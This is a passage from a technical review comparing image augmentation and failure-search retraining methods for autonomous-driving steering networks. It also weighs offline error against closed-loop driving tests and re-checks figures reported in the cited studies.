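With one run each, this is 0.014, which is larger than the gap. Reducing it to a third of the gap takes 18 runs each. Extra runs don't make up for a shortage of test drives, though, because a gap this small could reverse on other roads.

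Searching for the worst variant of each image also slows training. For each training image, the prediction (a forward pass) takes about one unit of time and backpropagation (a backward pass) about two. Trying ten variants first and training on the worst adds ten forward passes, raising the total from about 3 units to 13. An engineer who is short of computing time rather than footage should therefore also compare the methods at equal training time, which in this example gives random augmentation about four times as many training steps.

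### Random transformations, RandAugment and AugMix

The simplest kind of augmentation applies a new random transformation each time the network trains on an image. Over 100 passes, the network trains on up to 100 versions of the same image. A retraining set usually contains one or a few fixed versions of each image, so random augmentation can offer more variety, even without searching for failures.

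*RandAugment* (Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues, 2019) reduces the design of a data augmentation scheme to two numbers, N and M. For each image, it picks N transformations at random from a list of 14, including rotation, shear, contrast and brightness, and applies them one after another at the same strength, M.

Earlier methods such as AutoAugment searched for the best combinations of transformations and strengths, but the search turned out to be largely unnecessary. RandAugment, which drops most of the search, did at least as well on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. Both methods raised one classifier's accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. A bigger classifier that started at 84.0% reached 84.4% with AutoAugment and 85.0% with RandAugment. This is only indirect evidence about test generators, because AutoAugment looks for combinations that raise accuracy on ordinary images, not for failures.

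Cubuk and colleagues also found that larger networks and larger training sets do best with stronger augmentation. That may be why heavy augmentation did so badly when Du and colleagues trained a small steering network on the Udacity recordings. For a fair steering baseline, an engineer would try several strengths on a validation drive and leave out rotations, shears and shifts unless they also corrected the labels.

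AugMix blends several altered copies of an image with the original. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, use three copies by default and put each through one to three random transformations. For an original image x and copies x₁, x₂ and x₃, the result is

m × x + (1 − m) × (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃)

The weights w are random and add up to 1, and m is a random number between 0 and 1. A long chain of transformations can make a picture unrecognisable, whereas blending keeps the variety without moving too far from the original. AugMix also applies a consistency penalty to the original and two blended versions.

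To test classifiers on unfamiliar corruptions, Hendrycks and colleagues removed from training every transformation that overlapped with the test set. The average error of four networks on corrupted CIFAR-10 images was 29.0% with standard training, 27.2% with adversarial training and 12.5% with AugMix. Adversarial training might have done better if it had searched over fog and blur instead of tiny pixel changes.

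To use AugMix for steering, its penalty has to be changed to compare angles instead of class probabilities. Blending a shifted copy with the original also produces an image of a road with two sets of lane lines, which is a reason to keep the shifts small.

### Searching for the worst strength in steering

Among steering studies, *Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to comparing search with ordinary augmentation. It used nine kinds of alteration: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness. They searched for the most harmful strength of each alteration rather than for individual images that make the network fail.

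The strengths need a common scale, because a given amount of blur isn't directly comparable with a given amount of noise. Shen and colleagues used the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images through the features that a trained image-recognition network extracts from them. They define

sensitivity = change in mean accuracy / change in FID

Mean accuracy is the share of predictions within a given limit of the recorded angle, averaged over six limits: 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees. An error of 5 degrees falls within four of the six, so it scores 67%. On SullyChen, a public steering dataset, an ordinary network scored about 88% on clean images, 73% with the heaviest blur and 39% with the heaviest brightening. Steering was most sensitive to brightness and least to blur and noise.

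Using these curves, the team chose five strengths of blur, noise and distortion, and ten of each colour change (five darker, five lighter), spaced more closely where accuracy fell fastest. This gave 75 altered copies of the dataset. Training then went as follows:

1. Test the current network at every strength of every alteration.
2. For each of the nine alterations, pick the strength with the lowest mean accuracy.
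3. Train on those nine altered copies together with the clean images.
4. Repeat, then fine-tune on clean images alone, stopping if overall accuracy starts to fall.

The improvements of "up to 87% and 77%" claimed in the abstract, for multiple and unseen perturbations respectively, are percentage-point gains in mean accuracy. Each is the gain on the single most favourable test set, and both come from the Audi driving dataset. The average gains on Audi were 62 points for multiple perturbations and 33 for unseen ones.

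The ordinary network must have been extremely poor on the test set behind the 87%. To leave room for a gain of 87.6 points, it can have scored at most 12.4%, which means that at least a quarter of its predictions missed by 75 degrees or more. AugMix also improved it enormously, with best gains of 75 points on combined alterations and 73 on unseen ones. The margins over AugMix are therefore more informative than the headline figures:

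| Dataset | Combined alterations: average gain, Shen | AugMix | Unseen alterations: average gain, Shen | AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SullyChen | 22.1 | 15.5 | 13.5 | 8.9 |
| Audi | 62.4 | 50.2 | 32.7 | 27.4 |
| Honda, 11,000 images | 18.0 | 16.8 | 6.7 | 6.0 |
| Honda, 110,000 images | 48.6 | 47.7 | 18.3 | 16.3 |
| Waymo | 18.2 | 16.9 | 31.1 | 29.1 |

Shen and colleagues' method has the higher average in every comparison, but on Honda and Waymo the margin is two points or less. They report no repeated runs, saying these would take too much computing. They also split the frames at random in every dataset except Waymo, so the test images had near-duplicates in the training data.

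The comparison with plain augmentation, on SullyChen only, is closer still. For that baseline, the team trained on all the altered copies at once. Their own method also has an optional extra, which gives the network a fourth input channel describing the image's spatial frequencies. Any of the other methods could have used this channel too, so the version without it is the fairer one to compare. The average gains over the ordinary network, in points, were:

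| Training method | Clean | Single alterations | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All altered copies | −0.4 | 20.0 | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| AugMix | −5.2 | 15.0 | 15.5 | 8.9 |
| Shen, without the extra channel | 0.9 | 20.7 | 17.7 | 9.1 |
| Shen, with the extra channel | 2.1 | 23.9 | 22.1 | 13.8 |

Without the extra channel, choosing the worst strengths beat plain augmentation by about 6 points on combined alterations but by only 1 point on unseen ones, where it matched AugMix. Most of the full method's advantage on unseen alterations came from the extra channel.

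This is still some evidence that selection saves data, since the network trained on nine altered copies per round instead of 75 and did at least as well. But the experiment didn't include a network trained on nine copies with randomly chosen strengths. Such a network might have done equally well without the tests at every strength.

The unseen alterations were snow, frost, fog, motion blur, zoom blur, pixelation and JPEG compression. On SullyChen, the full method raised mean accuracy across five strengths from 53% to 83% in frost and from 56% to 81% in snow, but only from 53% to 66% in fog. In the thickest fog, accuracy reached only 56%. Pixelation hardly affected the ordinary network, so the overall average for unseen alterations includes some very easy tests.

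### Random strengths on the same steering task

Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues (2022), in *AutoJoin*, tried random strengths. Their method gives each image one alteration at a random strength, drawn from a range that starts at zero and widens as the network improves. During training, a second network, the decoder, also tries to reconstruct the clean image from the features that the steering network extracts. Two members of the team had worked on Shen and colleagues' method, which they re-ran for comparison. The mean accuracies on Audi were:

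| Training method | Clean | Single alterations | Combined | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 78.0% | 61.5% | 43.1% | 59.4% |
| AugMix | 78.0% | 73.9% | 58.2% | 71.5% |
| MaxUp | 78.9% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 76.8% |
| Shen | 80.5% | 78.8% | 67.4% | 75.3% |
| AutoJoin | 84.7% | 83.7% | 79.1% | 80.3% |

Shen and colleagues' method still beat AugMix, but its gains over clean training fell from the original paper's 62 points to 24 on combined alterations, and from 33 to 16 on unseen ones. MaxUp, which generates several random versions of each image and trains on the one the network handles worst, did better than Shen's method on both. On SullyChen, however, Shen's method did better on unseen alterations, scoring 78.5% to MaxUp's 73.5%.

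AutoJoin came first in every column without searching for failures, which shows that a much simpler procedure can make a steering network more robust. It doesn't prove that random strengths are better than the worst ones, because the decoder may account for much of the difference. Villarreal and colleagues report that AutoJoin used 90% less training data and took 83% less time per pass than Shen's method, which had needed 2.1 million images generated in advance.

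### Searching for the worst variant of each image

The strongest evidence for searching comes from classifiers. *Fuzz Testing based Data Augmentation to Improve Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Gao, Saha and colleagues, 2020) presents Sensei, which looks for a new worst variant of each training image in every pass. It stores each variant as a list of settings, such as a rotation of 1 degree and a shift of 2 pixels. A genetic search creates candidates by changing one setting at random or combining the settings of two variants. Sensei applies each candidate's settings to the original image and trains the network on the version that gives the largest error. The better candidates become the starting point for the next pass.

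Gao and colleagues compared this with three alternatives on 15 classifiers. One used a random variant in each pass. Another, worst-of-10, tried ten random variants and trained on the worst. The last followed the usual retraining procedure: train normally, search for failures, add the worst variant of each image, and train for five more passes. The score, robust accuracy, is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly under every rotation, shift and shear tried. The averages for each dataset were:

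| Dataset | Random variants | Retraining on failures | Worst of 10 | Sensei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 73.3% | 78.3% | 84.0% | 88.2% |
| Clothing | 63.0% | 68.2% | 75.1% | 79.7% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 57.4% | 43.7% | 65.8% | 70.7% |
| Faces | 71.6% | 70.2% | 76.9% | 81.8% |
| House numbers | 65.6% | 68.3% | 75.7% | 80.2% |
| Average | 66.2% | 65.7% | 75.5% | 80.1% |

Retraining on a fixed set of failures did no better on average than random augmentation. It did better on three datasets but much worse on CIFAR-10. Retraining was at a disadvantage because it had only five passes with the altered images, while the other methods used altered images for nearly all of training. Even so, the comparison directly tests the procedure that DeepTest proposed, and it suggests that an engineer who can train from scratch should at least try augmentation first.

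Searching for variants during training worked better than using random ones, by 14 points on average for Sensei. Worst-of-10 got two-thirds of that gain with a few lines of extra code and no genetic search. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment five times, and the differences between methods were large compared with the variation between runs, so these results are unlikely to be due to chance.

The gains are large partly because of how they are scored. An image counts as a success only if the network gets every variant right, so small improvements on each variant compound. If a test tried 100 variants of each image and the errors were independent, raising the accuracy on each variant from 99.7% to 99.8% would raise robust accuracy from 74% to 82%. For steering, the benefit might be much smaller when measured by the average error over all foggy images than by the worst error in fog. The tests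 also used the same transformations as training, so they don't show whether the advantage of searching extends to new conditions.

Sensei took nearly six times as long as standard training on the three classifiers for which the paper gives this figure. Random augmentation needs no extra forward passes, so it would have trained for far longer if the two had been compared at equal computing time. A faster version of Sensei skips images that the network already handles well. It took 25% less time than worst-of-10 on average, and its robust accuracy was between half a point and two points lower than with the full search.

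Neuron coverage did better here than in most other experiments. When Gao and colleagues had the genetic search favour neuron coverage instead of large errors, robust accuracy was within a point of the original method's on four datasets and three points lower on traffic signs. Accuracy was still well above that of random augmentation, but measuring coverage made training take 50% longer.

### Choosing among attack images

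Wang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *RobOT*, start from a large pool of altered images and ask which ones to add. Their rule uses the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels:

first-order loss = ε × the length of the gradient

Here ε is the largest pixel change allowed. If an altered image is already close to the worst one within that limit, further small changes barely raise the error, so the gradient is small and the value is near zero. One version of the rule takes half its images from each end of the range of values, and another samples evenly across the range, so both mix strong and weak attacks instead of using only the strongest.

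The team retrained four classifiers on 1% to 10% of each pool and compared its selection rules with DeepGini, which picks the images a classifier is least certain about. With equal numbers of images, the new rules raised accuracy on adversarial images by 30% to 85% more than DeepGini did, depending on the pool. These figures are relative, so a rise of 15 points instead of 10 would count as 50% more.

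They also ran their own generator and ADAPT, which is guided by neuron coverage, for the same length of time. After 20 minutes, ADAPT had produced more images (17,864 on average, compared with 13,667), but retraining on them improved robustness by 34%, compared with 51% for their own generator's images. Giving each generator the same time is good practice because the comparison then takes into account how long each method spends searching.

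Wang and colleagues did not compare against randomly selected images, so their margins show only that one selection rule beats another. DeepGini tends to choose images with small errors and could be worse than random choice. Wang and colleagues' rule also assumes small pixel changes. To use it for fog, an engineer would need the gradient with respect to settings such as the fog's density, and many image-editing effects don't provide that gradient.

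### When searching saves data

Searching is most useful when failures are rare. If 1% of random variants cause a failure, 1,000 random images contain about 10 failures, while a search could supply 1,000. The search adds little if 40% cause a failure, because random augmentation then supplies about 400. Sensei's results fit this pattern. Its lead over random augmentation grew from 14 points to 22 with six transformations instead of three, which makes bad combinations harder to find by chance. *Towards Building Robust DNN Applications*, an industrial case study from 2020, also found that a genetic search beat two random methods on an image classifier. However, the developers interviewed for the study wanted augmentation that didn't slow down training.

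The argument for broad augmentation is that a network's current failures may be a poor guide to which training images would help it most. *Bridging Clear and Adverse Driving Conditions* (2025) trained networks on real photographs from one kind of weather at a time. Performance in fog improved more after training on snow and rain than after training on fog. An engineer who found failures in fog and added only foggy images could have missed the larger improvement.

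Recent driving studies mostly measure whether training on altered images helps, not whether searching for failures helps more. In *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), for example, fine-tuning a segmentation network on altered images raised its overlap score from 0.36 to 0.52 in fog and from 0.38 to 0.65 in rain. *FrozenDrive* (2026), another example, replaces ordinary training scenes at random with artificial night or rain versions, and includes a baseline designed to isolate the effect of the added weather.

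*From Snow to Rain* (2026) has a more suitable design. It compares AugMix, random sampling and worst-of-k selection (worst-of-10 with k variants instead of ten) on traffic signs in snow and rain, and reports how much computation each one uses. The same experiment on a steering network, with whole drives kept out of training, would show whether Sensei's large advantage holds when the output is an angle and the weather is new.

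## Checking whether the retrained network drives better

Most of the retraining results so far come from offline tests. When the network drives, a bad prediction moves the car off course, and the next image shows the road from that position. A retrained network can therefore have a lower MSE than the original and still leave the road more often.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a car is on a straight road at 72 km/h and the network steers slightly left, along a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres. In DAVE-2's units (1/r), that is an error of 0.001. A constant error e moves the car sideways over a distance of s metres by about

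offset = ½ × e × s²

With a constant steering error to one side, the car is 1.8 metres off centre after three seconds, when it has travelled 60 metres. This is beyond the 1.5-metre limit that Ul Haq and colleagues use. If an error of the same size switches between left and right at every frame, ten times a second, the car drifts by only about 6 centimetres, even though the MSE is the same.

This calculation assumes that the network never corrects itself. If it instead steers back towards the centre by an amount k for every metre of offset, the constant error e holds the car at a steady offset of e/k. In the earlier example of DAVE-2's corrected labels, an offset of half a metre at 36 km/h required a correction of 0.005, so k is 0.01. An error of 0.001 then leaves the car 10 centimetres off centre. If fog hides the lane lines and k falls to a twentieth of that value, the same error leaves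 the car 2 metres off centre.

An offline test on ordinary recordings hardly measures k, because human drivers stay close to the middle of the lane. Foggy versions of those recordings also contain few examples of a car away from the middle, so retraining on them can lower the MSE in fog without teaching the network to steer back to the middle in fog.

### Prediction error and driving quality

*On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla, López and colleagues, 2018) tested how well offline error predicts how well a network drives. The researchers recorded 80 hours of driving in CARLA, a simulator of town traffic, and trained networks that differed in design, training data and other settings. Each network received an image, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left at the next intersection", and predicted the steering angle. An expert program controlled the throttle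 and brake. Each network attempted 25 trips in a familiar town in clear weather, and 25 in a new town in soft rain at sunset. They recorded how many trips it completed, how far it got and how often it committed an infraction, such as a collision.

Offline error and driving quality were only weakly correlated, and two networks with the same error could drive very differently. The correlation was especially low when the validation images came from a single forward-facing camera on a car driven by an expert, which is how most studies measure error. Error measured on images from side cameras predicted driving quality better. That fits the argument about k, because a side camera shows the road roughly as it would look from a car pointing off course.

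Codevilla and colleagues also tried other ways of scoring the same predictions. One multiplies each error by the car's speed and adds up the results over several consecutive frames before taking the absolute value, so errors in opposite directions cancel and a steady bias doesn't. Another counts the share of frames on which

|predicted angle − recorded angle| ≥ α × |recorded angle|

With α at 0.5, an error of 2 degrees counts if the driver steered 1 degree, but not if they steered 10. Codevilla and colleagues report that their proposed measures correlate with driving quality over 60% better than MSE. Researchers running a retraining study could calculate both from the predictions they already have, as long as the frames are in order.

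Those networks had to deal with junctions and other traffic, while Ul Haq and colleagues studied the simpler task of staying in lane. They tested two networks from the Udacity contest, Autumn and Chauffeur, on 50 random scenarios generated in PreScan, a commercial driving simulator. PreScan's autopilot drove each scenario to provide the correct steering angles. A network failed offline if its average steering error over the scenario exceeded 2.5 degrees, and failed in closed loop if it strayed too far from the lane centre. Whenever a network had a large average error, it also left the lane, but in many runs it left the lane despite a small average error. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues reached the same conclusion in an extended version of the study, *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021).

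The finding about large errors is weaker than it sounds, because 87% of the runs left the lane. Even if error size were unrelated to lane departures, ten runs with large errors would all leave the lane about a quarter of the time (0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.25).

### The seconds before a departure

Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2023), in *Model vs system level testing of autonomous driving systems*, dispute the other finding, that many departures from the road happen without large errors. They point out that averaging over a whole run can hide a burst of large errors just before the car leaves the road. The autopilot's steering angles are also poor labels for that moment, because the autopilot never drifted and so never had to steer back.

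They repeated the experiment with Autumn and Chauffeur on a small radio-controlled car, the Donkey Car, and on a simulated copy of it. For each network they made the car leave its 11-metre track 18 times by altering the camera images with noise, blur, weather effects and similar changes. They then took the last three seconds before each departure, found the most similar-looking training image for each frame, and used its steering angle as the label. An average error of at least 0.1, on the networks' steering scale, counted as an offline failure. The results were:

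| Car and network | Departures detected offline | False alarms on safe driving |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Simulated, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 0 of 18 |
| Physical, Autumn | 16 of 18 | 4 of 18 |
| Physical, Chauffeur | 18 of 18 | 5 of 18 |

The published table also gives 16 of 18 for Chauffeur on the physical car, but its totals and the text both imply 18. When Stocco and colleagues averaged over whole runs in the simulator, as Ul Haq and colleagues had done, they detected only 7 of Autumn's 18 departures and 9 of Chauffeur's.

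So the errors were there, but averaging had diluted them. Offline testing still can't replace driving, because the car has to leave the road before anyone can pick out the three seconds that matter. The test was also easier than the one a retrained network faces. The car left the road only with altered images and drove safely only with clean ones, so the experiment includes no case of a network coping with altered images, which is what retraining is supposed to achieve.

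The false alarms show the opposite problem: a network drives safely but gets a poor offline score. In one case the network began a left turn a few frames before the human driver did. In another it steered fully right through a bend the driver had taken more gently. Retraining could likewise raise a network's MSE by making it drive differently from the human without driving worse.

### Fine-tuning DAVE-2 while an expert watches

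Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco measured retraining in closed loop in *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025), the study whose segmentation results came up earlier. They used a version of DAVE-2 that controls both steering and throttle, in a driving simulator from Udacity. The experiment went as follows:

1. An expert controller, which knows the car's exact position, drives a set of training roads in clear conditions. Train DAVE-2 on the images and the controller's commands.
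2. Generate two new random roads, with lengths and curves unlike those of the other roads.
3. Let DAVE-2 drive them while software alters the camera images in real time, at five strengths for each transformation.
4. Meanwhile, have the expert controller calculate what it would do at each moment, without taking control. Use its commands as the labels.
5. Fine-tune DAVE-2 on the new images for one pass.
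6. Drive the original and fine-tuned networks on separate test roads, in clear conditions and in seven kinds of weather and lighting produced by the simulator.

This procedure avoids the labelling problems of retraining on altered recordings. When the altered images cause DAVE-2 to drift, the expert labels them with the command that brings the car back from its current position. The network can therefore learn to recover in bad visibility, which it can't learn from labels copied from a well-driven recording.

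A run failed if the car left its lane or took more than 200 seconds. Jitter is how quickly the car moves from side to side, relative to lane width, and is measured only on successful runs. The p-values in the table come from Fisher's exact test on the failure counts, since Lambertenghi and colleagues give none. They estimate how often a difference at least this large would arise by chance if fine-tuning had no effect.

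| Conditions | Success rate, as printed | Failures | p | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 64% → 78% | 5 → 3 | 0.68 | 2.32% → 5.20% |
| Dawn | 57% → 64% | 6 → 5 | 1.00 | 2.56% → 4.47% |
| Rain | 42% → 78% | 8 → 3 | 0.12 | 3.08% → 3.35% |
| Dark/overcast | 5% → 85% | 7 → 2 | 0.10 | 2.66% → 3.33% |
| Snow | 35% → 78% | 9 → 3 | 0.05 | 3.08% → 4.39% |
| Fog | 14% → 57% | 12 → 6 | 0.05 | 4.18% → 3.93% |
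| Moonshine | 21% → 78% | 11 → 3 | 0.007 | 2.68% → 3.98% |
| Starry | 21% → 78% | 11 → 3 | 0.007 | 2.78% → 3.29% |

The printed success rates contain two mistakes. Lambertenghi and colleagues say they used 15 test roads. With 5 failures, that would give a success rate of 67%, but the printed rate is 64%. With 14 roads and rounding down, every printed rate but one matches its failure count. The exception is dark/overcast before fine-tuning, where 7 failures on 14 roads give 50% but the printed rate is 5%, probably because a zero is missing.

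The headline gain of "up to 80%" comes from that row, but the corrected gain in dark/overcast conditions is about 36 points. The largest gain in any condition is about 57 points, under moonshine and starry skies. These are still big improvements, and over all eight conditions, failed runs fell from 69 to 28 out of 112.

The evidence is much weaker for any single condition. In clear weather, fine-tuning gained two roads out of 14, which could easily be chance. In fog it gained six, which is borderline. Fisher's test also treats the two networks' runs as unrelated, although both drove the same roads. A paired test such as McNemar's would suit the experiment better, because it counts only the roads where the two networks had different outcomes. The published totals for fog are consistent with fine-tuning fixing six roads and breaking none, which gives a paired p-value of 0.03, or fixing seven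 and breaking one, which gives 0.07.

Testing on more roads would make an improvement much easier to detect. If retraining fixes 20% of roads and breaks 5%, an engineer testing 14 roads would expect about three fixed and one broken, which gives a paired p-value of 0.63. On 100 roads, 20 fixed and 5 broken would give 0.004. Extra roads are easy to add in a simulator that generates them automatically, but testing on them doesn't measure how much the result depends on randomness in training. The engineer would have to repeat the fine-tuning to measure that, and Lambertenghi and colleagues report only one fine-tuned network.

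### What caused the improvement

The fine-tuned network had trained on altered images, but it had also trained on two more roads and for one more pass than the original. It had also learned from the expert's corrections to its own mistakes, which the first round of training didn't include because the expert was driving. Lambertenghi and colleagues didn't fine-tune a control network on unaltered images from the same two roads with the same expert labels, so the share of the gain that came from the transformations is unknown.

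The improvement could also come from the throttle. The expert controller slows down when the car is far from the lane centre, and the fine-tuned network may have learned to do the same. A slower car has more time to correct errors, so it could stay on the road more often even if the steering were no better. But in moonshine, the fine-tuned network finished its successful runs in 25 seconds on average, compared with 98 for the original, so slower driving can't explain the gain there.

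Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude more broadly that even unrealistic transformations make a network more robust to realistic weather. Their transformations included false colours, zigzag lines and black rectangles, which resemble nothing a driver would meet. The network's success rate rose in all seven kinds of simulated weather and lighting, none of which it had driven in before.

But the set also included fog, snow and brightness filters. The simulator makes its weather with moving particles and lighting changes instead of image filters, but the training and test conditions were still similar enough that these filters could have produced most of the improvement. Fine-tuning one network without the weather and brightness filters, and another with only those filters, would test the claim directly.

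The experiment also does not show that failures make better training data than other altered images. DAVE-2 drove under the chosen transformations whether or not they caused it to fail, and the procedure has no step that selects only the failures. In that respect, the experiment is closer to closed-loop data augmentation than to DeepTest's proposal.

### Smoother or shakier steering

Fine-tuning made the car less steady in seven of the eight conditions. Jitter more than doubled in clear conditions, though Lambertenghi and colleagues call the increases generally minimal.

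Part of the rise could come from the way they calculated it. The average covers only successful runs, and the fine-tuned network completed two roads in clear conditions that the original had failed, which were probably harder. That can't explain much of the difference, however. If the nine roads that the original completed had kept their old jitter of 2.32%, the two extra ones would have needed an average of

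(11 × 5.20 − 9 × 2.32)/2 ≈ 18%

to produce the new figure. It is more likely that the network steered less smoothly on most roads.

One explanation is mild forgetting, since few or none of the fine-tuning images seem to have been clear. The expert's corrections could also have trained the network to react too strongly to small offsets. A large k keeps the car near the centre, but the car overshoots and swings from side to side if the network reacts late or responds too weakly to the car's heading.

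Swinging of this kind doesn't affect the success rate until the car leaves the lane, and it may not affect MSE at all. Passengers would notice it, and it leaves less room for other errors. Lambertenghi and colleagues conclude that future work should balance robustness against smooth control. At a minimum, an engineer should compare jitter on the roads that both networks complete, at similar speeds.

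### Finding failures while the network drives

The same team has since extended its testing software in *PerturbationDrive* (Leonhard, Lambertenghi and Stocco, 2026), which describes a tool that alters the camera images in three driving simulators, including CARLA. Some of its effects now move realistically from frame to frame. For example, raindrops land on a simulated lens, stay there and slide down, instead of appearing in new places in every image. This is important for networks that use several frames at once, such as Rambo, because rain that jumps randomly could look like motion in the scene.

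The tool can also alter only the parts of an image that most affect the network's output, such as the lane markings. It finds these parts with GradCAM, which estimates how much each region of the image contributes to a prediction.

Its search varies the number of turns in the road, how sharp they are, and the type and strength of the transformation. An evolutionary search needs the types in some order so that it can move from one to a slightly more harmful one, so Leonhard and colleagues ranked 49 types by how much they had degraded DAVE-2's driving over 2,450 test runs. The search runs each candidate combination for 30 simulated seconds, measures how far the car strays from the lane centre, and builds new candidates from the most harmful ones.

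Searching this way takes far longer than searching through photographs. The default settings allow up to 7,500 runs, or about 62 hours of simulated driving. But every failure it finds is a driving failure, so an engineer doesn't have to guess whether an error of 6 degrees on one image matters.

PerturbationDrive is a testing tool, and Leonhard and colleagues don't report retraining a network on the failures it finds. But an engineer could use it to run a better version of the 2025 experiment. They could fine-tune one copy of DAVE-2 on the seconds before each failure and another on the same number of seconds from randomly altered drives, both with expert labels. Comparing both copies on new roads with held-out transformations would show whether searching for failures improves the driving.

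### From the simulator to the road

All the driving gains in the 2025 experiment were measured in one simulator. Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the gains may not carry over to real roads, where cameras have their own noise and wear and the scenes are more complex.

Even two simulators can give different results. In the team's tests before fine-tuning, false colours cut DAVE-2's success rate to 24% in the Udacity simulator but only to 82% in the Donkey Car simulator. With changes in contrast, the success rate was 90% in Udacity and 52% in Donkey Car. The team had trained a separate DAVE-2 for each simulator, so the networks differed as well as the images and physics. They tested the fine-tuned network only in Udacity, because Donkey Car has no weather.

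Ul Haq and colleagues were more optimistic about simulated images. They matched simulated sequences to real ones from the Udacity dataset and found that the networks' average errors differed by less than 0.1, or 2.5 degrees. But 2.5 degrees was their limit for an offline failure, so even a slightly smaller difference could decide whether a network passes. They also matched the sequences by the angles the networks predicted, not by how the images looked.

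Amini and Nejati (2024), in *Bridging the Gap between Real-world and Synthetic Images*, found a bigger difference. They trained four steering networks (DAVE-2, Autumn, Chauffeur and Epoch) on images from the Udacity Jungle dataset and tested them on images from BeamNG, another simulator. The average absolute error was 0.245 on held-out Udacity images and 0.522 on BeamNG images. They describe this as a gap between real and synthetic images, but acknowledge that Udacity Jungle, their "real" dataset, was not recorded in the real world. The experiment therefore measures the gap between two artificial sources, not between a simulator and a real road.

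Amini and Nejati's paper shows that a network can fail in a simulator because of how the simulator draws the road. They built an image translator, SAEVAE, that makes BeamNG's images look more like the training images. With the translator running, the four networks went out of their lane 24% to 40% less often over 100 random roads. The paper's claim of "up to 80%" matches a different measure, the car's average distance from the edge of the lane. Retraining on BeamNG failures without the translator might partly fit a network to BeamNG's textures, which would improve its score in BeamNG but would not help on a real road.

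Unfamiliar images can also make offline error misleading. Amini and Nejati calculated the correlation between each network's prediction error and the number of times it left its lane. For Chauffeur, the translator raised this correlation by 1.32. A correlation can't be higher than 1, so without the translator it was at most −0.32, meaning Chauffeur tended to leave the lane less often when its prediction errors were larger. For DAVE-2, the translator lowered the correlation by 0.10.

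The closest any of these studies came to a road test was driving a Donkey Car around a printed mat at no more than about 5 km/h. Stocco and colleagues didn't retrain their networks on the failures they found there, but the mat would be a good place to test retrained networks, because a car that drives off course on it harms nobody. For a full-size car, an engineer could start by recording drives in real fog with side cameras like those DAVE-2 used. Comparing the original and retrained networks' predictions on the side views would show whether retraining had strengthened the steering back towards the lane centre, before anyone let the retrained network drive in fog.
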